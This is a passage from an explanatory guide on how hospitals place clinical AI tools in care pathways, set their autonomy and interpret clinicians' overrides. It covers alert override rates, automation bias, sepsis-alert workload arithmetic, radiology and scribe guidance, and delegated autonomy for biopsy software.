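# Overriding clinical AI: placing a tool in a care pathway, training its users, and departing from its advice

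## What clinical AI produces and what it means to override it

Clinical AI is software that uses data about a patient to help with that patient's care. Hospitals and clinics use it to read X-rays, estimate which patients are likely to get worse, check prescriptions, write notes and suggest treatments. Many of these tools are clinical decision support systems, which give a clinician (a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other health professional) information or advice about a particular patient and leave the decision to the clinician. Others act by themselves. Both kinds will sometimes be wrong about a patient, and a clinician then has to override the software, which means deciding to act differently from what it indicates.

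The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025), official advice to clinicians, separates tools that apply simple rules, such as which medicines should not be combined, from machine learning, which can help to interpret medical images, and generative AI, which produces text such as consultation summaries. Rule-based products have been on the market far longer, and the Commission warns that the newer kinds carry substantially different risks. This matters for the evidence on overriding because most of the long research record concerns rule-based medication alerts.

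### Outputs along a care pathway

A care pathway is the agreed sequence of steps, decisions and responsible staff for patients with a given problem. For example, when a man comes to an emergency department with fever and confusion, a nurse measures his temperature and blood pressure, a doctor examines him, a laboratory tests his blood, someone decides whether to start antibiotics, and a ward team takes over. An AI system may be used at any of these steps. What it produces is its output, and there are six broad kinds.

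| Kind of output | Everyday example | What an override looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows the patient's last kidney test beside a new prescription | The doctor sets the old result aside and prescribes for weaker kidneys, because the patient has been vomiting for two days |
| Risk score | A number for the chance that a ward patient will get worse within a day | The nurse calls a doctor at once although the score is low |
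| Alert | A warning that a new antibiotic may set off a recorded allergy | The doctor prescribes it anyway, since the patient has taken it safely before |
| Recommendation | Advice to start a particular blood pressure medicine | The doctor starts a different one |
| Draft | A consultation note that software writes from a recording | The doctor corrects a dose that the software misheard |
| Action | A pump that adjusts a patient's insulin by itself | The nurse stops the pump and sets the dose by hand |

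One product can produce several of these, and a software update can move it from one kind to another. The Commission gives the example of an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. If the scribe begins to add recommended tests or treatments to its summaries, it becomes a medical device under Australian rules. The doctor who used to check a draft for accuracy now also has advice to weigh, and may not have noticed the change.

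The absence of an alert is also an output when the tool could have raised one. If a tool screens every chest X-ray for a collapsed lung and leaves one unmarked, staff will tend to read that as a finding that the lung is not collapsed.

### Six responses, four of them overrides

Suppose the system warns that the feverish man may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends a standard antibiotic. The doctor can accept the advice and give that antibiotic. She can change the advice by giving a different antibiotic, or reject it because she thinks the fever has another cause. She can defer the decision while she repeats a measurement. If treatment has already begun, whether she ordered it or the system started it automatically, she can reverse it. If the system had issued no warning, she could still have treated him for sepsis on her own judgement.

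A clinician overrides the system by changing, rejecting or reversing its output, or by acting when it is silent. Accepting the output is not an override. Neither is deferring a decision, which a hospital should count separately because the clinician has not yet disagreed with anything. The Commission's advice allows for deferral, since it tells clinicians to investigate further when an output contradicts their clinical intuition. But a doctor who keeps repeating tests while a patient with sepsis goes untreated has in practice rejected the alert, even if the record shows a deferral.

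Other writers define overriding differently. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Altitude, uses three responses: accept, modify and reject. These apply only to a recommendation on the screen, so the scheme excludes cases where a clinician acts when the system has produced nothing. This is a serious gap for safety, because a missed case can do as much harm as a false alarm.

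### Right and wrong, followed and overridden

An output can be correct or incorrect, and the clinician can follow or override it. That gives four combinations, shown here for the sepsis alert.

| | Clinician follows the output | Clinician overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output correct** | Correct acceptance: the man has sepsis and gets antibiotics promptly | Wrong override: he has sepsis, and the doctor dismisses the alert |
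| **Output incorrect** | Wrong acceptance: he does not have sepsis, and gets treatment he does not need | Correct override: he does not have sepsis, and the doctor looks for the real cause |

Sorting real cases into these boxes is harder than it looks. A risk score of 20% is neither right nor wrong for one patient, who either gets worse or does not. Staff can test it only on many patients, by checking whether about 20 in every 100 with that score get worse. To judge a single case, they need a cut-off above which the score should prompt action. For alerts and recommendations, someone has to go back to the notes and decide whether the advice suited the patient. "Wrong" in the table means that the decision did not fit the facts, not that the clinician acted badly. A doctor may have had excellent reasons, given what she knew at the time, for an override that turned out to be mistaken.

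Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output over one's own judgement or other evidence. It leads to the lower left box through what the Commission and most of the medical literature call errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on an incorrect output. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, describes a study of computer-read heart tracings in which the software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt them. This is also a wrong acceptance of an output, because the clinician is treating the system's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

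Definitions of "commission error" vary slightly, which affects what a study counts. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reserves the term for cases where the clinician holds information that contradicts the advice. The Commission's definition covers any action on an incorrect recommendation. The narrower definition comes closer to capturing automation bias, because a clinician can also weigh all the evidence independently and make the same mistake as the machine. A single wrong acceptance therefore does not prove automation bias, though a pattern of them despite plainly visible contrary evidence is much stronger evidence of it.

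Omission may be the more dangerous of the two. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. It also describes a related state, automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch an error when the system has usually been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. Omission errors are also harder to find afterwards, because the computer records a click when someone dismisses an alert but not when an alert fails to appear.

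The opposite fault, wrong override, is the rejection of good advice. A hospital that simply pushes staff away from one fault makes the other more likely. If it tells clinicians to distrust the tool, they will reject correct outputs along with incorrect ones, and if it presses them to comply, they will accept more incorrect ones. Both faults matter because the tool's advice can have a large effect on errors. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

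### What the medication alerts taught

Long before hospitals had machine learning, doctors who ordered medicines by computer saw pop-up warnings. The software compares each order with the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and interrupts the doctor if it finds a conflict. Researchers have counted responses to these alerts for more than twenty years, and writers on clinical AI often cite their finding that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of them.

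The figure comes from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Singh and colleagues trace a similar range, 49% to 96%, to a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues. Each end of the 2020 range comes from a single study. The 46.2% comes from a study of hospital inpatients that pooled several kinds of alert. Poly and colleagues list three of those kinds separately, and the rates for all three were higher, between 51.9% and 81.9%. The rates have not come down over time. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings, and it cites early studies with rates of 58%, 88% and 95%.

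The usual explanation for frequent overrides has been alert fatigue. Designers do not want to miss a dangerous prescription, so they set the software to warn at slight signs of risk. Most warnings are therefore irrelevant, and busy doctors learn to dismiss them by reflex, including the few that matter. There is good evidence for this, but it does not justify treating the override rate itself as the measure of failure, as many writers do.

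If a system issues 100 alerts and 7 are correct, a doctor who judges every alert correctly will override 93. Another doctor might follow 7 false alarms and override the other 93 alerts, including all 7 correct ones. She has the same override rate but has missed every patient the system correctly flagged.

The 7 in 100 is close to a measured figure. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed the medical records for 382 medication alerts and found only 28, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting those alerts to be poor, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole system was probably higher. For those 20 medicines, though, a high override rate was appropriate.

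Poly and colleagues' review includes an even clearer example of alerts that performed differently despite similar override rates. In one study of outpatients, doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers who checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' charts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

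Overriding can still put patients at risk. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined drug interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. They reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. About two thirds (68.2%) were appropriate. The remaining 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues summarise, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries for every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 for every 100 appropriate ones.

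Override records also include doctors who clicked past an alert but said they would do what it advised. Among the most common reasons doctors gave for an override were "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust the dose as recommended". Singh and colleagues open their paper by calling decision support systems "by most measures, ignored". The override figures can neither establish nor refute that claim, because a doctor who gives "will monitor" as the reason may or may not go on to do it.

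Singh and colleagues are more persuasive on what should replace the old reading. They treat an override as information about why the clinician departed from the system's advice, and they name five sources: the clinician knows something missing from the record, disagrees on the same facts, lacks the time or staff, must follow a local protocol, or does not feel able to carry out the advice. Each calls for a different remedy, and only some involve changing the software. They also question what agreement shows. In one of their examples, a clinician accepts 95% of recommendations out of habit, so the acceptances reveal almost nothing about whether the advice is good. The company has an interest in this view because it builds systems that learn from such data, and the paper does not yet report tests of its predictions. Even without those tests, the basic point holds that a low override rate needs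 explaining as much as a high one.

### Why the question is pressing now

Patients appear to accept AI in medical decisions largely on the condition that a doctor can overrule it. In November 2026 the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America published surveys of 5,330 US adults and 1,007 clinicians. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports that 56% of the adults would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, interprets the results the same way.

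For medical images, 53% were comfortable with AI doing the review if a doctor could override it, 52% with a doctor doing the review with some help from AI, and 13% with AI doing it without a doctor. Patients were about equally comfortable with AI or a doctor doing the initial review, provided that a doctor could make the final decision.

Clinicians underestimate this willingness, but it is unclear by how much. Thompson gives a gap of 20 percentage points, calculated by subtracting the 36% of doctors who thought most of their patients would be comfortable from a share of patients, and the two figures do not measure the same thing. Patients' comfort also depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. For diagnosis alone,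 47% were open to AI if a human does a final review, and 3% to AI on its own. Pew described a human review of every case, while Gallup described only a doctor who can step in, which is a weaker safeguard if the doctor is busy or inclined to trust the machine.

In the Gallup survey, 89% of clinicians had used AI for work in the past year. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of its 1,692 respondents currently used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Much of this use is looking things up, summarising research and writing notes, but 53% of the primary care doctors in the Gallup survey had used AI to review patients' test results or imaging. Only 20% of clinicians had received any formal training on AI, so the share formally trained in when and how to depart from a tool's output can be no larger, and is probably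 a good deal smaller.

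## Deciding who uses the tool, for which patients, and at what point in care

Few clinicians are trained in AI, so a hospital cannot leave each of them to work out what a tool is for. Managers and senior clinicians have to decide this before launch and record it in a statement of use, a page or two that names the decision the tool should help with, the patients it covers, the staff who see its output and what they do next. Without one, it is hard to say what counts as a good override. If a sepsis alert built for adults goes off for a nine-year-old, a nurse who ignores it has not rejected good advice, because the tool should never have scored the child.

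The fullest instructions come from radiology. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) sets minimum standards for UK hospitals introducing an approved tool. The College's newer *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* still refers hospitals to the 2024 document for the launch. In Ireland, the Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), which sets standards for care services, issued final national guidance in July 2026 (O'Shea, 2026, *HIQA publishes first national guidance on AI in healthcare*). The January consultation version, HIQA's *Draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe Use of AI* (2026), covers roles and tool failure in detail. HIQA kept the draft's four principles, but an Irish hospital should take exact wording from the July text.

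NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers AI scribes. All of this advice comes from expert panels and consultations. It is a good list of what to decide, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how many errors a careful statement of these decisions will prevent.

### The statement of use

A hospital might fill one in like this for an invented sepsis alert.

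| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision to be helped | Whether a doctor should examine this patient for sepsis now |
| Users | Ward nurses and ward doctors. Therapists, porters and students do not see the alerts |
| Patients | Adults on the general medical wards, except pregnant women and patients receiving only end-of-life care |
| Required inputs | Temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure from the last four hours, and a blood test from the last day |
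| Position in the pathway | After each set of nursing observations, before a doctor has assessed the patient |
| If the tool alerts | The nurse repeats the observations and calls the ward doctor, who comes within 30 minutes |
| If it stays silent | Usual care. A worried nurse calls the doctor anyway |
| If an input is missing | The screen shows "no score" and the nurse uses the paper chart |
| Nights and weekends | The on-call doctor comes, or the senior doctor on duty if the first is busy |
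| If the tool is down | The nurse in charge tells the ward, and staff score every patient on paper |

The decision in the top row should specify who does what, which "Detect sepsis" does not. For chest X-rays, the Royal College of Radiologists distinguishes between telling normal images from abnormal ones, picking out cancer, and looking for many conditions at once, and each of these leads to a different next step. The College also wants hospitals to ask whether AI is the right solution. An alert will not shorten the wait for patients with sepsis if they are waiting because one doctor covers four wards.

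The hospital's purpose also has to match the manufacturer's intended use. The College considers this match fundamental to choosing a supplier, and warns that regulatory approval does not show that a tool is effective, or worth its price, in a particular setting. Intended use also helps to determine whether software counts as a medical device under both US Food and Drug Administration and British criteria. NHS England considers scribe software probably a device if it summarises speech as well as transcribing it, but probably not if it only transcribes.

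Naming the users also means agreeing who will not use the tool. If the viewing system shows the AI's marks to anyone who opens an X-ray, an emergency doctor with no training in the tool can see them at night, hours before a radiologist reports. The College suggests limiting access to trained staff but concedes that the software may not allow it. In that case, everyone who can open the images needs to know what the marks are useful for and that they are provisional until a trained reader confirms them. Under the HIQA draft, managers are responsible for the decision to use a tool and for monitoring it, while staff are responsible for how they interpret its output.

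Which patients to include depends on where the evidence came from. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care tells clinicians to ask the developer what data trained the tool, and warns that those data may not match a patient's other illnesses. In an invented case in the HIQA draft, buyers delay purchasing software that finds frail older people because a foreign developer built it and its data may not resemble Irish patients. They go ahead partly because the developer assures them that the data were diverse. That assurance is weaker evidence than a test on local patients, which the Royal College of Radiologists considers important.

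Patients and clinicians can rule out a tool in the consulting room. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, which Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) dates to April, a clinician cannot use a scribe if the patient does not want it. The clinician may also judge a conversation too sensitive to record. If the scribe has translated the consultation, someone who understands the other language may need to check the note.

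The list of inputs matters because a tool may give no alert simply because it lacks data, for example if nobody has taken a patient's temperature since the morning. Radiology has a similar problem, because the lack of an alert from a tool that checks head scans only for bleeding doesn't show that the skull is intact. In 2026 the College consulted on a second edition of *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, which would require the software to send a notice when its analysis is complete. The software would also have to list the abnormalities it checked for and its accuracy for each.

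Every output needs a next step that the hospital has the staff and equipment to carry out. If a suspicious chest X-ray leads straight to a CT scan, the radiology department needs enough scanner time and staff to do the scan. The College advises recording how the pathway performs before the tool is introduced, so that the hospital can detect a later rise in CT scans.

A table of who uses the tool should have a separate row for nights. If a 3 a.m. alert goes to a doctor who left at 6 p.m., the log will record it as ignored, although nobody chose to override it.

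The HIQA draft also calls for a contingency plan for when a tool fails. When an AI scribe fails, it is usually obvious, and NHS England wants staff to be ready to write their own notes. A failed alert system is harder to spot, because staff would also see no alerts if every patient on the ward were stable. Showing the time of the last score on the screen is a simple way to help them notice. Once the tool is working again, someone also has to check the patients it did not score during the failure.

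### Four positions in the pathway

An AI system can analyze a case before or after a clinician reviews it, or in place of one of two clinicians. It can also only set the order in which clinicians review cases.

Using the tool to sort the queue affects the clinician's judgement least. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a false alarm just makes other patients wait a little longer. The main danger is that a scan with a bleed the software missed may be delayed behind a run of false alarms, so the hospital should set a maximum wait for every scan, whatever its rank. In its 2026 draft, the College prefers queue sorting for urgent findings. A suspected brain bleed raises the scan's priority, and a radiologist reads it sooner.

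However, under the same draft, the reporting list would store the AI's findings, such as "haemorrhage", so that radiologists can sort by them. A radiologist who picks a scan from that list has seen the AI's finding before opening the image. A hospital that wants radiologists to read scans unprompted should therefore hide the finding and show only the priority, although the priority is still a hint.

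Showing clinicians the tool's output before they assess the patient is the fastest arrangement, and the only useful one for a ward alert, because without the alert perhaps nobody would be examining the patient at that hour. The drawback is anchoring, where the first opinion a person hears pulls their own towards it. For example, a doctor called to the bedside by a sepsis alert arrives already thinking about sepsis.

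In the third position, the output serves as a second check. The College's 2024 guidance advises training users to interpret the image themselves before looking at the AI's findings, and it suggests that the software could require an extra click to reveal them. This gives the patient two opinions that are closer to independent. If the system records the clinician's first view, the hospital can also see later whether she changed her mind and whether the change was right. Working in this order takes longer, and a tired reader may skip the click or make it before interpreting the image. Even so, it is the better default when a clinician will look at the case anyway and a few minutes' delay does not matter.

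The 2026 draft complicates this advice because it would require the AI's analysis to be ready before a human starts reading. A radiologist could still read first if the result stayed hidden, but the draft calls for hiding it only from trainees. For them, it calls for marks that the viewer can switch off, since marks saved permanently into the image cannot be hidden. The draft does not say whether qualified radiologists should read before or after seeing the AI's result, so the hospital's statement of use has to specify the order.

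The fourth position puts the AI in place of one reader. Many European breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, and software could supply one of the two readings. The argument for this is mostly about staffing. According to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026), Ireland's BreastCheck service has missed its screening target three years running and is consulting suppliers about AI. The newspaper cites Swedish research in which AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers while potentially halving radiologists' workload. A reduction that large is hard to achieve unless fewer people read many of the mammograms. But the Swedish figures come from radiologists and software working together, so they are weak evidence of the software's accuracy alone. The Irish notice mentions only augmenting radiologists and does not commit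 the service to replacing a reader.

If a hospital does replace one of its two readers with AI, the remaining reader becomes the only human check at that step. If she sees the AI's opinion first, her reading may not be independent of it. She should read without it, and another radiologist should settle any disagreement between her and the AI.

### How many alerts, and how many overrides

Before launch, the hospital needs to estimate how many alerts the tool will produce. Suppose the sepsis alert screens 1,000 admitted patients, of whom 50 (5%) have sepsis. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning it flags 80 of every 100 patients with sepsis, and its specificity is 90%, meaning it does not flag 90 of every 100 patients without sepsis.

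The tool flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 patients. Staff therefore see 135 alerts, about 30% of which are right.

Clinicians who judged every patient perfectly would reject 95 of the 135 alerts, an override rate of 70%. They would also treat the 10 patients the tool missed, for a total of 105 overrides. These figures belong in the statement of use. A rate far below 70% would suggest that staff are following false alerts, while a rate far above it could mean that they are dismissing true ones or that the patients differ from those the hospital planned for.

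If each of the 135 alerts takes 20 minutes of staff time, they take 45 hours in total, nearly 32 of them spent on patients without sepsis. Reaching 40 sick people sooner may justify that time, provided the ward has enough staff. This estimate assumes one alert per patient. A tool that repeats its warning every few hours could produce several hundred alerts, so the hospital has to decide whether to count alerts or patients.

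The numbers of false alerts and missed cases change considerably with the threshold (the cut-off for an alert) and the group of patients. Each row below again describes 1,000 admissions, with invented figures. The last column adds the false alerts to the missed cases, because staff who always judged correctly would override the tool in both.

| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Alerts that are right | Overrides by perfect staff |
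|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical wards, as planned | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% | 105 |
| Lower threshold (sensitivity 90%, specificity 80%) | 45 | 190 | 5 | 19% | 195 |
| Higher threshold (sensitivity 60%, specificity 96%) | 30 | 38 | 20 | 44% | 58 |
| Planned-surgery ward, 1% have sepsis | 8 | 99 | 2 | 7% | 101 |
| High-risk ward, 20% have sepsis | 160 | 80 | 40 | 67% | 120 |

Lowering the threshold finds five more patients but adds 95 false alerts, or 19 for each extra patient found, and increases the work from 45 hours to 78. Raising it avoids most of the false alerts but misses ten more people. Which is better depends on how much harm a delay does, how much harm needless antibiotics do, and how many staff are on duty. The clinicians who will answer the alerts should help choose the threshold rather than simply accept the supplier's default.

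Moving the tool to other patients can matter even more. On the planned-surgery ward, the tool is just as accurate, but only 7% of its alerts are right, and a nurse would be correct to dismiss 99 out of 107. On the high-risk ward, two thirds of its alerts are right, so it looks much better, but it misses 40 patients instead of 10.

In practice accuracy would probably change as well, because many patients have a fever or a fast pulse after an operation without having sepsis. If specificity on the surgical ward fell to 80%, there would be 198 false alerts for 8 true ones, so only about 4% of alerts would be right. The Royal College of Radiologists similarly says that a test sample of images has to resemble the patients whom doctors refer, because some will have other conditions that mimic the disease.

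Manufacturers do not normally state how often a tool will raise alerts at a particular hospital, because that depends on how common the condition is there. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore recommends running the tool in shadow mode, in which it runs on real patients but the staff caring for them do not see the results. Reviewers then check a sample of its findings to estimate how often it raises false alarms.

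Shadow mode is better at predicting workload than at measuring missed cases. A thousand admissions contain only 50 patients with sepsis, and if the tool catches 40 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The College suggests adding a set of known positive and negative cases from the hospital's own records, which shows more clearly what the tool misses. But this set should not be used to predict what share of alerts will be right. With 50 sepsis patients and 50 others, the tool would produce 40 true alerts and 5 false ones, so 89% of its alerts would be right, three times the share expected on the medical wards.

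### How use drifts, and how a hospital notices

A tool can start to be used on new kinds of patients without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the hospital closes its planned-surgery ward for repairs and sends those patients to the medical wards. The software selects patients by ward, so it starts to score them. If 1,000 surgical admissions join the original 1,000, true alerts rise from 40 to 48 while false alerts rise from 95 to 194. The share of alerts that are true falls from 30% to 20%, so the override rate of a nurse who overrides every false alert and no true ones rises from 70% to 80%. A manager who looks only at that rate may conclude that the nurses have grown careless. Splitting the alerts by type of patient would show the cause.

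Use of a tool can also spread to the wrong staff without anyone noticing. An agency nurse covering a shift may start answering alerts that nobody has explained to her, or a junior doctor may get used to reading the AI's marks on X-rays because the official report doesn't arrive until morning. Both may be using the output sensibly, but the hospital never assessed the tool for users like them.

A tool can also come to be used for a new purpose. A GP might ask a scribe, a product meant for writing notes, what the consultation missed and receive a list of possible diagnoses. NHS England warns that users can take a scribe beyond its intended purpose without meaning to, and it requires suppliers on its national register to build in safeguards. A software update can also take a tool beyond its intended purpose.

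The most direct way to notice drift is to compare the log with the statement of use each month, counting outputs by ward, patient age, user role and time of day, and looking for anything the statement does not allow. If the statement excludes children, a sepsis score for a child is a fault to fix. If therapists are opening the alerts every day, either the access settings are wrong or the therapists have a need that the original group overlooked. NHS England advises hospitals to collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and includes usage in what they might monitor. In its draft, HIQA expects checks that staff follow the instructions for use. Where the software can enforce a rule, for example with an age filter, it should, because this is more reliable than sending staff a memo.

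A hospital's logs will not show tools that staff have brought in themselves. Under HIQA's draft, one named person keeps an inventory of the AI tools in use, and staff may use only those the service has authorised and supplied. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care gives clinicians the same rule, and points out that publicly available tools may not have been designed for health care. Managers can't tell from a rule whether staff are following it, so they also have to ask staff what they use and why, and make it safe to answer honestly.

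AI scribes can do worse with certain accents, with speech disorders and with people speaking a second language. If a clinic's scribe keeps garbling these consultations, staff may stop using it for those patients, who are then routinely excluded without anyone having decided that they should be. NHS England asks hospitals to confirm that a scribe works across accents, and to watch whether any group hesitates to seek care because it objects to the technology.

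## Deciding how much the system may do before a clinician reviews the case

A statement of use specifies who sees an output and when. It must also specify the system's degree of autonomy, meaning how much it does before a clinician reviews the case. The same software could show a doctor a blood result or send a prescription to the pharmacy before she has seen the case. When the system does more before her review, she can only override it later, and she can undo less of what it has done.

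### Five degrees of autonomy

The table shows how five arrangements would handle a patient's request for more of his usual blood pressure tablets. The last column gives the safe state, which is what the pathway falls back to when the system fails or someone switches it off.

| Degree of autonomy | What the system does | When the doctor can override | What an override can undo | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
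| Information only | Shows his last blood pressure and kidney test | Any time before she prescribes | Nothing has happened yet | She looks up the results herself |
| Recommendation | Advises renewing the tablets | Any time before she prescribes | Nothing has happened yet | She decides without the advice |
| Action after approval | Prepares the prescription and sends it once she approves | Until she approves | Everything, until the pharmacy hands over the tablets | Requests wait in a queue that staff can see |
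| Action unless vetoed in time | Sends the prescription at 5 p.m. unless she stops it | Until 5 p.m. | Everything before the deadline, and less and less after it | The system sends nothing and the requests join her queue |
| Action alone with later audit | Sends the prescription at once, and a doctor checks a sample later | Only afterwards | The tablets he has not yet taken | New requests go to a doctor, and someone checks the recent ones |

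Approval and veto rules lead to different results when the doctor does nothing. Suppose 60 prescription requests arrive at 1 p.m. and she can check 10 an hour. By 5 p.m. she has checked 40. If the system needs her approval, the other 20 patients wait until tomorrow. If it sends prescriptions unless she vetoes them by then, the other 20 go out unchecked, and the log may look as though she accepted them. A veto makes sense only if waiting would do more harm than an occasional wrong prescription, and if she has time to check every prescription before it goes out. The log should separate prescriptions she opened and let through from those she never saw.

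When the system acts before a clinician reviews the case, staff can override it only by reversing what it did, and some actions are much easier to reverse than others. Staff may need only a minute to correct the record of a scan wrongly reported as normal, but they cannot undo a delay of weeks in the patient's treatment. A hospital should therefore consider how long an error could go unnoticed, as well as whether staff could reverse it.

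Switching a system off is not always safe. An insulin pump that stops leaves the patient without insulin, so it should fall back to a fixed dose that a doctor has set in advance. The EU's AI Act will require a way to stop high-risk systems, but the hospital still has to plan for what happens next and have staff available to take over the work. If software that handles 200 renewals a day fails, those requests go to doctors whose schedules no longer have room for them.

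### Should the system recommend anything?

Clinicians experience information from an AI quite differently from a recommendation, according to the Shared CAIRE project, which researchers in York and Bradford ran with NHS clinicians. The two look alike in the table because in both cases nothing happens until the doctor acts. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) report the project's results in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* and advise hospitals to use AI that gives clinicians information but no recommendations, at least until the law on faulty products changes.

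The project recruited 21 clinicians in diabetes care and obstetrics, from trainees with two years' experience in the specialty to consultants. Each worked through three mock cases, most of them with an actor as the patient. The diabetes doctors had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin, and the obstetricians whether to advise a caesarean section. The AI was a mock-up whose outputs the researchers had written beforehand. In each specialty, it agreed with clinical guidance in one case, contradicted the guidance in another, and oversimplified an ambiguous situation in the third. The researchers paired the cases with six models of support.

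| Model | What the clinician received | How clinicians responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | One described a sense of freedom |
| 2 | A recommendation | One found it too black and white, and doubted her own judgement |
| 3 | Relevant information, such as risk figures, with no recommendation | Generally preferred |
| 4 | Information and a recommendation | Some worried that the AI had missed the patient's circumstances |
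| 5 | A decision that the AI had already agreed with the patient, for the clinician to sign off or reject | Every clinician chose to call the patient in anyway |
| 6 | A transcript of the AI's conversation with the patient, plus a recommendation | Some found the transcript too long to search |

Clinicians liked having statistics they would otherwise have had to look up. They disliked recommendations that left out what the patient wanted. One obstetrician objected that the AI's recommendation didn't account for a woman's trauma from her previous birth, which was an important reason to consider a caesarean. Several described doubt or guilt when they disagreed with the AI's advice, and one diabetes doctor felt pressure to start insulin when he would otherwise have continued with changes to diet and exercise.

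The response to Model 5 matters most for anyone planning to let a system act after approval. The model was meant to save time, but every clinician chose to see the patient as well, so the approval step would have saved them none. However, the clinicians were new to the tool and knew that researchers were watching. After a year of using it, and with a full waiting room, some would probably sign off more readily, whether or not they had good reason to.

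The evidence for Model 3 is weaker than the firm advice suggests. Lawton and colleagues support the claim that it was "generally preferred" with quotations, but don't report how many clinicians preferred it. Each clinician tried three of the six models, so each model had only about ten users, and roughly half the clinicians never tried Model 3. The study recorded how clinicians felt about the models but did not establish which one led to better decisions.

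The peer review cannot fill that gap, because only about five of its 81 reviews concerned a consultation without AI, which is far too few for a comparison. Outside clinicians reviewed the consultations from transcripts. (Lawton and colleagues give the number of reviewers as 27 in one place and 28 in another.) They agreed with 73% of the outcomes and rated 10% of the consultations below expectations.

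Information can also steer a clinician. The doctor who spoke most strongly about how unpleasant it was to disagree with the AI was describing a Model 3 consultation, in which the AI made no recommendation. Someone also has to choose which risks appear on the screen. Showing the risk of a rupture during labour but not the risks of surgery comes close to recommending a caesarean.

Withholding recommendations has a downside too. In the electronic prescribing experiment described earlier, incorrect advice raised errors by more than correct advice reduced them. Even so, if those effects held elsewhere, advice that was right more than about 60% of the time would reduce errors overall. This assumes that clinicians working alone make as many errors in cases the software gets wrong as in cases it gets right, and that all errors do equal harm. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. But many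 tools are right much more than 60% of the time, and a hospital that hides their advice gives up a benefit that could be large.

Withholding the recommendation is hardly workable for some jobs. The whole purpose of a sepsis alert at night, for example, is to get a nurse to call a doctor.

Lawton and colleagues accept that systems that make recommendations may have value later, but they want product liability reformed first because the clinician is currently likely to take all the blame for a bad outcome. Legal reform would not, however, enable the software to take account of a traumatic birth. For decisions that depend on what the patient values, such as how to give birth, withholding the recommendation is a sensible default regardless of the law. The case for withholding it is much weaker where there is a right answer that staff can check, or where the main danger is that nobody acts.

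### Delegated autonomy

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a system should handle the cases that meet set criteria on its own and pass the rest to clinicians. Four of the paper's eight authors, including Lawton, also worked on Shared CAIRE. Both this proposal and the white paper aim to spare clinicians from checking a machine's recommendation on every patient. The white paper does so by removing the recommendation, while delegated autonomy lets the system handle the cases that seem safest without a clinician.

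In each case, the AI decides alone, the clinician decides without seeing any AI output, or the clinician decides with the AI's help. Six factors determine which of these happens, and Jia and colleagues illustrate the factors with COBIx, software that examines biopsies (small tissue samples) from the large bowel.

| Factor | Question to settle | Answer for bowel biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Is the job narrow, with inputs that staff can define exactly? | Adult bowel samples with one standard stain. Blurred slides and other tissue go to a pathologist |
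| Clinical context | What might the patient's history reveal that the software cannot see? | A past transplant, or an abnormal camera examination of the bowel, sends the case to a pathologist |
| Criticality | How much harm would a wrong answer do? | Even a small area of suspected cancer makes the sample abnormal, and a pathologist must see it |
| AI confidence | Is the software usually right when its confidence score is high? | Only samples that it confidently calls normal can skip review |
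| Known AI errors | Which cases does it tend to get wrong? | If it proved poor at finding a particular infection, suspicion of that infection would send the case to a pathologist |
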